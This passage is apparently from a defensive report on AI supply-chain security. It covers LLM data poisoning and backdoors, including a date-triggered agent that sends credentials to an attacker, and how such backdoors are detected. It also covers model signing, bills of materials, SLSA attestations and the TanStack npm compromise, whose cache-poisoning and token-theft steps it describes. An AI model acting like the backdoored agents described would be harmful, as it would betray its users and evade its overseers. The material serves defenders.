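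The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how well the backdoor worked. A company that fine-tunes on purchased examples therefore can't rely on its own clean data to dilute a few bad ones.

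It is less clear how much the 250-document result applies to a real chatbot. The researchers chose a backdoor that produces gibberish because gibberish is easy to measure during training, but an attacker would usually want something more useful. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. The largest model in the study is also small by current standards.

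An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can create more useful backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that works normally until the date in its instructions falls in 2026, then makes one extra tool call that sends credentials to the attacker. We can't infer from this how many poisoned web pages would produce the same behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

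Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to turn up so few poisoned documents. Suppose the largest model's 260 billion training tokens came from 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. An automated filter could easily find random gibberish, but it would have more trouble with a fluent paragraph that contains a false claim or an unusual phrase.

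Smaller datasets are easier to check. If the chatbot company buys 5,000 example conversations for fine-tuning, its staff can read them all, and should look especially for odd phrases that recur with the same kind of answer. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses. If the publisher provides hashes of the content from when it compiled the list, the company can compare each download with its hash. This detects content that an attacker has changed since then by buying one of the domains, but not text that was already poisoned.

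Most companies that download a model never see its training data. They have to look for a backdoor in the model itself.

### How far anyone can detect a backdoor

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The model does well in all the bank's tests, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

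They define "undetectable" by comparing an honestly trained model, h, with a backdoored one, h′. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1]| is negligible.

This means no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell the two apart much better than guessing. The paper has separate results for testers who can only ask the model questions and for testers who can also inspect its weights.

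If secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security already assumes, an attacker can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that testers cannot detect just by querying the model. Without the key, they cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. This backdoor can also survive further training.

The result for testers who can inspect the weights is stronger but covers fewer models. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody can efficiently detect this tampering, even with the weights and the training data. Their proof covers Random Fourier Features, a method that trains a simple classifier on randomly generated features. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular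 grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. They prove a similar result for neural networks with a single hidden layer, under a different assumption. Neither proof covers a modern language model trained in the usual way.

An attacker who can only poison the data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, starts from the fact that a poisoned model has to learn its trigger from examples. Let S be a set of inputs, each labelled as a trigger or not. Training on S produces a model, and a check B shows whether the backdoor fires on an input x. Together they give a rule for recognising triggers:

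h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker had can run the same training and get an equally accurate rule for recognising the trigger. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's model could not have learned it either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument.

This is consistent with the 2022 theorem because the two results assume attackers with different powers. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who builds the model or controls the randomness in its training, while Kaneko assumes one who can influence the model only through labelled examples. Kaneko's proof does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised to carry a secret. It also deals with identifying the trigger once the defender has examples of it. A company that has just downloaded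 a model has no such examples and may not know whether there is a backdoor.

Practical detection has had some success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a method that tries to extract the poison a model has memorised and then reconstructs the trigger. The method detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, though, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms about one time in eighteen. In a harder test, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the method found a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models.

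Some methods can hint at a backdoor's trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a copy of Llama 2 that repeats a hostile phrase when a prompt starts with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and similar phrases. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would have given an investigator a good idea of where to look next.

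Other methods detect a backdoor when it activates. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares a model's answers with a baseline of safe ones. It claims 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms on an existing backdoored model, so all of its errors must have been missed attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict almost perfectly when it is about to misbehave. Such methods may help while a chatbot is running, but before deployment they work only if someone happens to enter the trigger.

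None of this contradicts Goldwasser and colleagues, because the detection studies used backdoors that researchers had trained into language models with ordinary methods, mostly with fixed triggers, rather than cryptographic backdoors. Nor does the theorem make searching for ordinary backdoors pointless. A detector that finds 36 out of 41 would be worth running on a model from an unknown uploader, but its results would be much weaker evidence about a model from a supplier with the skill and motive to design a backdoor around the detector.

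### Templates, wrappers and reused names

An attacker can change what users see without touching a model's weights. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, showed this by altering the wrapper and the configuration file that came with a model. Neither file looked suspicious on its own, but together they changed the model's answers after it generated them. The researchers tested 15 language and vision-language models. Without defences, the altered answers appeared in 91 to 100% of cases on the five models in their main test.

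They then tried several defences on those five models. Scanning the configuration file or the wrapper on its own left the change working in 71 to 80% of cases, because neither scan checked how the two files interacted. A signature that covered the weights but not the wrapper and configuration left it working in 75 to 82%. A signature over the whole bundle blocks the attack, provided the signer had clean files to begin with.

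The experiments altered answers only in harmless ways, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer. The method requires a secret value on the machine that runs the wrapper, so a stranger who uploads files to a hub would also need some influence over how the victim sets up the system. Even without this method, running a stranger's wrapper without reading it carries much the same risk as running an unknown package, because a wrapper is a program. For a simple chatbot, the company may find it easier to write its own.

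A model's name can also mislead. On Hugging Face, a model's address combines the account name and the model name. If a hub lets people register abandoned account names, a stranger can put a different model at the old address. Programs that fetch the model by name would then download the stranger's version, as would new users following old tutorials. npm's Trusted Publishing had a similar flaw involving abandoned GitHub names.

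A company that already uses the model can protect itself by requesting an exact revision, which the hub identifies by a hash. The stranger's new repository would not contain that revision, so the download would fail. Keeping an internal copy is safer because the chatbot keeps working if the original disappears. Neither measure helps a company that first finds the model after the stranger has taken over the name. That company needs to confirm the address with the developer through another channel, such as the developer's current website.

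### Accepting one model

Suppose the chatbot company finds a quantised version of a well-known open model, uploaded by someone it has never heard of. It could check the model as follows.

1. **Find out whose model it is.** The company should go to the original developer's website and follow the link from there. If it can, it should download the original and quantise it itself, which removes the unknown uploader altogether. It then records the revision and a hash of every file, checks the developer's signature if there is one, and saves a copy internally. It still does not know whether the developer is honest or whether someone has broken into the developer's account.

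2. **Get rid of files that can run code.** The company keeps the safetensors weights and deletes any pickle files. These may include minor leftovers, such as the saved training settings that Kellas and colleagues found alongside some fine-tuned versions of recent models. If the weights come only as pickle, the company can convert them to safetensors on a disposable machine, using a restricted loader. Any backdoor in the weights will survive the conversion.

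3. **Read everything else.** A programmer compares the template, configuration and scripts with the original developer's versions and asks for a reason for every difference. The company should turn off any setting that lets the model run code from its own repository. If it needs a wrapper, it should write one or review the supplied one together with its configuration. Reviewers can miss things, especially when the harm depends on how several files interact, and the software that loads the model may have flaws of its own.

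4. **Run the model in isolation.** The company loads the model in a container with no internet access and no real credentials, and records what it tries to do. It should also ask the model some questions, because some attacks start only then. A model that tries to open a network connection or read files outside its own folder should be rejected unless there is a good explanation. Code that waits for a later date, or that notices the monitoring, could still get through.

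5. **Test how the model behaves.** The tests should use the exact quantised version that will go into service, with fake versions of its tools. The company can compare its answers with the original model's and look for unexpected tool calls. It should also repeat some questions with different dates and languages, since the agent in *SilentCall* would have passed any test that used a 2025 date. If the budget allows, a specialist can run a trigger-reconstruction tool. A clean result covers only the triggers that somebody tried or the tool could find, and a well-designed cryptographic backdoor might not be among them.

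6. **Limit what the model can do.** The chatbot should be able to look up only the current customer's orders, and a person should approve refunds above a modest amount. The company should log all tool calls and check the hashes of the weights, template and wrapper each time the service starts. These limits reduce the damage from a backdoor that nobody found, but they will not stop the model from giving a customer false information.

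If the company later fine-tunes the model or changes its quantisation, it should repeat the behaviour tests, because either change can alter what the model does. It should repeat all six steps for any new version from the developer.

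## Signing models and verifying the signatures

A company that records the hash of a downloaded model can tell later whether the file has changed, but not whether the first download was the right one. If the hub page lists a hash, anyone who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. A signature is harder to forge, because making a valid one requires a key or an account that the hub does not control. A valid signature proves that whoever controls that key or account approved that exact file, but not that the file is safe or that the signer is honest.

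### How a developer signs a model

A model is usually a folder of files: the weights (often split into several parts), a configuration file, a prompt template and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing such folders, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format and its accompanying free tool. The procedure has five steps.

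1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It writes the names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest. This one signature covers every file, because the manifest contains every file's hash.
4. The developer publishes the signature as a small separate file beside the model, which stays as it was.
5. Before loading the model, the user's program hashes the downloaded files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks that the signature on the manifest comes from the expected key or account.

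The signature file follows the format of Sigstore, a signing service for ordinary software. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the file's three layers. The innermost is a statement that lists the model's files and their hashes, the next adds the signature, and the outermost adds the certificates or public key that a user needs to check the signature. In the paper's own system, a signature file with a single hash for the whole model took 558 bytes.

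The developer chooses which files to sign. Arif and colleagues, whose attack altered a model's wrapper and configuration, report that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle, because they treat templates and configuration files as code that people will keep editing. Users can also weaken the check. IBM tells people who verify its models to make sure first that nobody has added, removed or changed any file in the folder, but its instructions also set the tool to ignore Git's version-control files. A user who adds many more exceptions may exclude a file that the software loads.

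The signing tool is itself a package on PyPI, so a malicious version could report that every signature is valid. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends checking the tool's hash when installing it.

### Long-lived keys, short-lived certificates and the public log

OMS lets the developer choose how to sign, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists four options. The simplest is a bare key. Two others use a certificate, a document that ties a key to a name. Developers can get a certificate from an authority that users already trust or issue their own, though Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-issued certificates. The fourth is Sigstore.

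With the first three, the developer normally keeps a private key for a long time and gives users the matching public key, so they can check signatures offline. Kliukovkin (2026) notes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that sites cut off from the internet need this kind of signing, because checking a Sigstore signature normally means contacting public services. But a thief who copies the private key can sign anything in the developer's name, on any machine, and the developer may not notice.

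Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer or the training system first logs in to an account to prove its identity. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that is tied to that account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signing program signs the model and records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list designed so that nobody can remove or alter an entry without being detected. The developer publishes the model with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.

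By the time anyone downloads the model, the certificate will have expired. The signature is still good, because the log entry shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

The log is also meant to expose signatures that the developer never authorised. Sigstore gives the example of a rogue insider who releases a model as if the company had signed it. The log does not block that release, and users who check the signature will find it valid. Someone at the company has to watch the log for entries that match no planned release. A company with many releases probably needs a program that compares the log with internal release records every few minutes. A thief with a stolen long-lived key can sign offline and leave no entry in the log.

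Whichever option the developer picks, the user has to know whose signature to expect. Anyone can open an account and sign a model with Sigstore, so a valid signature from an unknown account means very little. To check one of IBM's Granite models, the user gives the tool both a particular IBM email address and the address of IBM's login service. The user has to specify the login service because a different one might confirm the same email address without checking it properly.

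### Four attacks on a three-file model

Suppose a developer signs a model made up of three files. Their hashes, shortened to four characters, are 7c1e for the weights, a04b for the configuration and e93d for the template. The chatbot company downloads all three and checks them against the developer's identity.

If one byte of the weights changes in transit, the company's program computes a completely different hash, perhaps 52f8. The manifest lists 7c1e, so the check fails. The company cannot tell from the failed check whether an attacker or a faulty disk caused the change, but it should download the file again in either case.

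Next, an attacker breaks into the hub and swaps the template for one that adds a hidden instruction to every prompt. The new template's hash is 1b66, which does not match the manifest. The attacker can edit the manifest to list 1b66, but the developer's signature was made for the old manifest and does not match the edited one. The attacker can also sign the new manifest from their own account. That signature is valid, but it names the attacker's account instead of the developer's, so the company's program rejects it.

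A better option for this attacker is to delete the signature and hope that the company accepts unsigned models. Kliukovkin has proposed signature checks for KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of servers, and argues that the server must refuse to start if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. A mode that only warns is useful while a company is moving to signed models, but it gives no protection. Refusing to start lets an attacker who controls the storage shut down the service, a risk Kliukovkin accepts.

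An attacker can also substitute an older release that the developer really did sign, perhaps one with a known flaw. All the hashes match and the name is right. To catch this, the company has to specify the model's name and version as well as the signer, or pin the hash of the release it has approved.

In the third case, the attacker steals the developer's account and uses it to sign a malicious release through Sigstore, and the release passes the check. The attacker who published LiteLLM's malicious October release was in much the same position, since the project's own pipeline signed the package. Sigstore's log will contain an entry that the developer did not make, and a developer who is watching it might warn users within the hour. A long-lived key stored on a separate device would have stopped an attacker who had stolen only the account.

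In the last case, someone plants a backdoor before the developer signs the model, for instance by poisoning the training data, and the developer then signs it in good faith. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later step, including when the model is uploaded to a hub and when another team trains it further. Google adds that this protects users only if the training system has not been compromised. The signature would also be valid if the developer had planted the backdoor on purpose.

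| Event | Hash list on the download page | Signature from the expected developer | What else might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte changes in transit | Caught | Caught | A failed load, sometimes |
| Someone without the key swaps the template and updates the listed hash | Missed | Caught | Comparing the template with an earlier copy |
| Someone restores an old signed release | Missed | Missed | Checking the version or a pinned hash |
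| A thief signs from the developer's account | Missed | Missed | The developer watching the log |
| The model has a backdoor before signing | Missed | Missed | Behaviour tests or a search for triggers |

The signature is still useful if a backdoor goes undetected at first. If researchers find the backdoor a year later, investigators can use the signature to show which identity approved the file, and the developer cannot easily claim that someone else altered it after signing.

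### Who signs models

NVIDIA has gone furthest. It says that it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using its own key and a public certificate, and the catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* also says they are all signed. However, NVIDIA's description of its security process says only that the company has started signing, with the "eventual goal of complete coverage". Customers should therefore check that the version they want has the badge.

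NVIDIA's catalogue includes other developers' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on its copy of Llama shows that NVIDIA published the files. A customer who wants to know whether they match Meta's release has to trust NVIDIA or compare the files' hashes with Meta's.

IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing checks. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write OMS, says Google's model hub Kaggle is also adopting the format.

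Most open models are on Hugging Face, which had more than two million by late 2026, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). There appears to be no published count of how many have an OMS signature. The closest figure is old and is for signed commits, which are signatures on individual changes to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) examined 63,182 repositories and found that 132 (0.21%) had signed commits. Only two verified organisations had even one such repository. Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), so outsiders could not check these signatures and had to rely on the website's "verified" label.

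The share of signed models has probably grown since then, as OMS did not exist in 2023. Even so, a company that refused all unsigned models in late 2026 would have fairly few to choose from. It could instead download an unsigned model once, put it through the checks in the previous section, and sign the approved copy itself.

Few systems check signatures automatically. NVIDIA's model-serving software automatically compares hashes after a download, but the customer has to run the signature check separately. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that checking signatures when a server downloads a model was still a manual job. Red Hat distributes an add-on for Kubernetes, the software that manages many server clusters, which checks models before they start, but only on services that an administrator has marked. Kliukovkin's proposal would build the check into KServe's downloader, but the project was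 still reviewing it.

### How long the check takes

Hashing takes most of the computation, because the signature covers only the short manifest. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model from 2019, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a normal processor, depending on the hash function. They list the model at 8.6 gigabytes, so the slowest rate is about 330 megabytes a second. At that speed, NVIDIA's copy of Llama 3.1 would take nearly seven minutes. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) similarly report in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that a 100-gigabyte model can take several minutes.

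A seven-minute delay is a minor nuisance for a company that installs a new model twice a year. It matters more for a service that adds servers whenever demand rises, because each new server would have to finish hashing the model before it could answer requests.

Kliukovkin's measurements suggest that hashing a file while it downloads adds little time. A 140-gigabyte download took 2,220 seconds with or without hashing. Hashing the file after the download raised the total by 53%, to 3,407 seconds, because the machine had to read the whole file from disk again. The test disk was slow, at 125 mebibytes a second, and the processor could hash much faster than that. On a server with a very fast disk and network, hashing might become the bottleneck.

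A check during the download cannot catch changes made later. Kliukovkin acknowledges that another program with access to the same storage could alter the model after the check, and that the server may restart without checking again. Gan and Ghodsi want to verify a model every time it loads, and they cite the ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's internal models. Verifying at each load would help against an insider who alters a signed model, but not against one who interferes with training.

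The Sentry system hashes a model's weights on the graphics processor (GPU) after loading them into its memory. A standard hash function works through a file in order, with each step depending on the one before. Sentry instead cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes thousands of them at once. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one value is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. Sentry's fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as Sigstore's method on an ordinary processor. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with SHA3, a hash function that ordinary processors handle slowly. The gains were smaller with the more common SHA-256, for which ordinary processors have built-in instructions. With that function, Sentry was about 52 times as fast for the same model on a data-centre GPU. Signing the result took about 9 milliseconds.

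Sentry works only on NVIDIA GPUs, and the largest model in its tests is very small by current standards. A Merkle tree gives a different value from an ordinary file hash, so the developer and the user must both use Sentry's method. Sentry hashes only what is in GPU memory, so the user needs a separate check for the template and any other file that is never loaded there.

Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, take a similar approach and aim to support GPUs from several makers. They claim that their method adds less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That would require a GPU to read more than a terabyte of memory per second, faster than the card in Gan and Ghodsi's main tests can, so buyers should measure the added time on their own hardware. Spoczynski and Melara also want the hardware to prove that nobody tampered with the check itself. They say this depends on a future Intel technology,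 while the faster hashing works on existing GPUs.

Sentry can check datasets too, which is awkward because training programs usually shuffle the examples and may mix several suppliers' data. Sentry hashes each example separately and adds the results:

H(dataset) = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ) mod q

Here h(xᵢ) is the hash of one example, and "mod q" keeps the total at a fixed length. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the examples can be shuffled, and Sentry can keep a separate total for each supplier. With 128 suppliers, checking all the signatures took 128 milliseconds. The total is complete only after the program has read every example, so if the check runs during training, the model will already have learned from any altered data it detects, and the company will have to discard that run.

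### Fine-tuned, merged and quantised models

OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it. Several others may work on it in between. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original developer's signature no longer matches, and it shouldn't, because the developer never approved the new version. The fine-tuner can sign the result, but users can't reliably tell from that signature which model the fine-tuner started from. The same problem arises when someone merges two models, since neither original signature applies to the result.

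Spoczynski and Melara argue that one signature is not enough for a model with many makers, and that each maker should vouch for its own part. They do not build such a scheme, and they warn that checking the signatures one after another takes longer with each added maker. A signed record of each step, called a provenance attestation, is one way to link the makers' contributions.

Some changes leave part of the original model intact. An adapter, for example, is a small file of additions that the software applies to an unchanged base model. The user can check the base against its developer's signature and the adapter against its maker's. Neither signature shows that the two belong together, so someone could pair a signed adapter with the wrong signed base. Sentry can also hash each layer of a model separately. If a fine-tuner changed only the last few layers, a user could confirm that the others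 still match the original, though the changed layers could contain a backdoor. The signature file remains small, at up to 294 kilobytes for a model with 932 layers.

People who run models on their own computers most commonly use quantised ones. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the developer typically signs the full-precision weights, while users download a smaller version that a third party made from them. The third party can sign the smaller file, but a dishonest one can sign a backdoored file just as easily. To check whether the file came from the signed weights, a user has to quantise those weights again and compare hashes. This can work because quantisation, unlike training, gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software.

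Quantising the same model on a different machine often gives a different result. Liu and Tsai quantised one model into four formats on two types of computer, and three of the four came out different. The cause was a compiler setting that lets the processor combine a multiplication and an addition into one step, which changes the rounding very slightly. With the setting off, all four matched. The effect on quality was too small to distinguish from chance.

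They then examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the usual format for such files. Two had no model files. None of the other 198 documented how the publisher had made the file in enough detail for someone to repeat the process from that record alone, partly because GGUF has no field for this information. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data (measurements that guide the rounding) were available or could probably be found.

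In a trial on eight files from four repositories, Liu and Tsai could reproduce only one file from what its page disclosed. Once they had also worked out some small missing details, namely the compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on a standard PC processor. They never found the right settings for the eighth file, which came from an older version of the software. In a separate test, they recomputed one publisher's calibration data from the same text and got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 parts of the finished model. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration data itself.

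Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a fuller manifest, with hashes of the original weights and calibration data and a record of the software and settings. Anyone could then repeat the quantisation and detect a substituted file. This check would not detect an original model designed to become harmful once quantised, because repeating the quantisation would reproduce the harmful version exactly.

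Until publishers do this, a company that quantises a model itself can check the developer's signature on the full-precision weights before quantising them, then sign the whole resulting folder with its own key. It can then configure its servers to load only what it has signed.

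## Recording where components came from

A signature shows who approved a model but not what went into it, which a company needs to know when a component turns out to be bad. A bill of materials lists the components, and a provenance attestation also records how and where a component was produced. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework that grades how well a build pipeline protects and records what it produces. Its specification compares a bill of materials to the ingredient label on food, and SLSA's own rules to the hygiene standards and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable.

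### What an AI bill of materials lists

Suppose a dataset publisher announces that last year's edition contained poisoned documents, and the chatbot company wants to know whether its model was trained on that edition. An ordinary software bill of materials lists only packages and their versions, so it wouldn't show this. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets, and it is most useful when it records which datasets each model was trained on.

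The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. Both were first designed to list ordinary software. SPDX 3.0 added separate entries for models and datasets, which it links through named relationships such as "trained on". CycloneDX has treated models as a type of component since version 1.5. An entry for a model can include a model card, a structured description of the model's purpose, design and test results that can also refer to its training datasets.

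Both formats can record details that matter little after an attack, such as the model's technical limitations. A buyer who wants to trace a compromised component needs far fewer details.

| Question after a compromise | What the buyer needs | In SPDX | In CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do we have the bad file? | Exact version and a hash | Version and hash of the package | Version and hash of the component |
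| Who can tell us more? | Supplier and download address | Supplier and download location | Supplier and external references |
| Did our model learn from the bad dataset? | A link to a fixed edition of the dataset | "Trained on" relationship | Dataset entry in the model card |
| Does our model descend from the bad one? | A hash of every parent model | "Descendant of" relationship | Ancestors in the pedigree field |

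A model's hash matters more than its name, because quantised versions often share the original's name. Dataset names are also unreliable. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a web source or data vendor can change a dataset's content without issuing a new version number. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS solve this problem within one organisation by giving each state of a dataset a permanent reference.

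Some components also work properly only in combination. An adapter needs the exact base model it was trained on. If the chatbot searches documents through an index, the index works only with the embedding model (which turns text into searchable numbers) that produced it. Cesarano and Monperrus want a lock file for the whole AI system to record such pairs. The company can record only a name and a date for a rented model, which the provider can change at any time.

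A bill of materials lists the components the company has, but not which responses a bad component affected. To trace those responses, Cesarano and Monperrus propose labelling every response with the versions of the model, prompt template, document index and filters used to produce it. They say mainstream serving software does not do this yet.

Publishers often leave this information out, at least on model pages, which are where the available evidence comes from. Cesarano and Monperrus, citing the 2023 study of Hugging Face repositories, report that provenance information there is widely incomplete. Liu and Tsai found similar gaps in the quantised models they examined. A tool that generates a bill of materials from a model's page will reproduce these gaps, and a bill can satisfy either format while leaving most of the training history blank.

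The Stanford Internet Observatory recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B because the dataset contained abuse material. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could automate this, because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it. A buyer should therefore read a blank dataset field as "unknown" and ask the supplier to fill it in, preferably in the contract.

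### What an attestation contains

A supplier can make mistakes or lie in a bill of materials. An attestation is harder to fake if a system outside the supplier's control writes and signs it.

The usual format comes from in-toto, an open framework for signing a record of each step in a production process. An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists the names and hashes of the files it describes, and a predicate, which contains the information about them. A separate field identifies the kind of predicate, because the format can carry build records, vulnerability scans or code reviews.

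In a build record that follows SLSA, the predicate has two parts. The build definition covers the kind of build, the parameters that somebody set from outside, and the dependencies that the build used. The run details identify the builder, meaning the platform that did the work. For a package from TanStack, the family of web-development packages mentioned earlier, the essential content might be:

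- **Subject:** one package file and its hash
- **Source repository:** TanStack/router
- **Workflow and branch:** release.yml on main
- **Builder:** a machine hosted by GitHub

How far a customer can rely on these entries depends on who could have altered them. SLSA's *Build* grades this in four levels.

| Level | What it requires | Tampering it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | None |
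| Build L1 | A record of how the supplier built the package | Honest mistakes; an attacker can easily forge the record |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Changes after the build |
| Build L3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds from each other and from its signing secrets | Changes during the build |

The level applies to a package but not its dependencies, so a package built at L3 can include a library with no record. A high level also does not show that the code is well written, or that the supplier is honest, since a malicious company can build malware on an excellent platform.

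### How a verifier uses one

The verifier, which might be a program that runs before each installation, first checks the signature, confirms that the package's hash matches the subject, and looks up which level it trusts this builder to meet. It then compares the rest of the record with a policy written in advance. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* recommends checking at least the builder, the source repository, the build type and the external parameters, and rejecting any unrecognised parameter.

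A policy for TanStack might accept only packages that GitHub's hosted machines built from the TanStack/router repository, using the release.yml workflow on the main branch. An attacker who builds a malicious copy from their own repository can get a valid attestation, but it will name that repository instead of TanStack/router. A verifier that checks only whether a valid attestation exists would accept the copy.

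Finally, the verifier can apply the same checks to the dependencies in the record, and then to their dependencies. This step is optional, and SLSA version 1.0 did not require the list of dependencies to be complete.

A policy like this would have stopped some of the attacks described earlier, provided the projects published attestations and users required them. The impostor behind torchtriton could not have produced a record from PyTorch's repository, and the attackers who uploaded LiteLLM's March releases with a stolen PyPI token would have had no record from LiteLLM's pipeline. In October, however, the attacker used LiteLLM's own pipeline, so a policy that checked only the repository, workflow and builder would probably have accepted the result. The TanStack attack in May had already exposed this weakness.

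### The TanStack compromise

TanStack builds and publishes its packages through GitHub Actions, which runs a project's automated workflows. When the release workflow runs, GitHub can issue it a short-lived identity token, which npm accepts as proof that the workflow belongs to TanStack, so the project does not need to store an npm password in GitHub Actions.

SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an analysis named after the worm involved, describes how the attacker combined three weaknesses.

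1. **Running code in the project's repository.** Anyone can copy a public repository into a fork of their own and propose a change from it. TanStack's bundle-size.yml workflow ran code from such proposals with access to the main project's resources. The attacker made a fork, put malicious code in it and opened a proposal.

2. **Poisoning the cache.** GitHub Actions keeps downloaded packages in a cache so that later runs need not fetch them again. The attacker's code placed malicious files there under the label that the release workflow would look for.

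3. **Taking the token.** When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the poisoned files. They searched the memory of the program running the workflow, found the identity token and used it to publish directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step, with its conditions, played no part.

OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the security advisory, adds that the attacker renamed the fork to avoid notice and reused memory-searching code from a March 2025 attack on another GitHub tool. Between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two of each, without changing the release workflow file. Both workflow runs failed because a test found a problem, but the packages were already on npm.

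Each malicious package contained an undeclared 2.3-megabyte file and a new optional dependency called @tanstack/setup. No package of that name existed on npm. The entry pointed to a commit (a saved change to the code) in the attacker's fork. GitHub served that commit as though it belonged to TanStack's repository. During installation, npm fetched the commit and ran its script, which started the malware and then deliberately failed. Because the dependency was optional, npm silently discarded it, leaving no trace among the installed packages.

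The malware collected cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and keys for logging in to other machines. It sent them out through the network of Session, an encrypted messaging service. It also found the other packages each victim maintained and republished them with the same malware.

### A true record of a compromised build

According to SLSA's account, the attestations on the malicious packages listed the correct repository, workflow, branch and builder. A GitHub machine had run TanStack's release workflow on the main branch, and that run had produced the malicious packages. The attestations did not show that the packages contained the code TanStack's maintainers intended to publish, though a customer might naturally infer this, and the build platform had no way to check.

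Kurmi (2026), whose firm StepSecurity detected the attack, reported that the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, and The Hacker News repeated the claim. The SLSA project agrees that the signatures were valid but says npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, because the platform is not required to isolate builds from one another. Level 3 does not allow a build to poison another build's cache, affect a later build's environment or access the platform's secrets, and the project says all three happened in this attack. The project's explanation is more convincing, because the level depends on how the platform works, which cannot be determined from a valid signature.

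Accounts also differ on what started the release run. Peyton Kennedy of the security firm Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News, says the attacker's commit in the fork triggered it. According to Kennedy, npm then issued a publishing token because TanStack had approved the whole repository as a publisher, not just one branch and workflow. If that is right, a narrower approval would have blocked the attack. According to SLSA, the run was release.yml on the main branch, which a narrower approval would still have allowed. The attestations support SLSA's version, but narrowing the approval is sensible in either case.

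### How it reached Mistral AI

Compromised versions of three npm packages from Mistral AI, the French model developer, appeared about three hours after the TanStack releases. Customers use these packages to connect their programs to Mistral's models. A malicious version of the company's Python package, mistralai 2.4.6, followed shortly after midnight UTC and stayed on PyPI for two to four hours.

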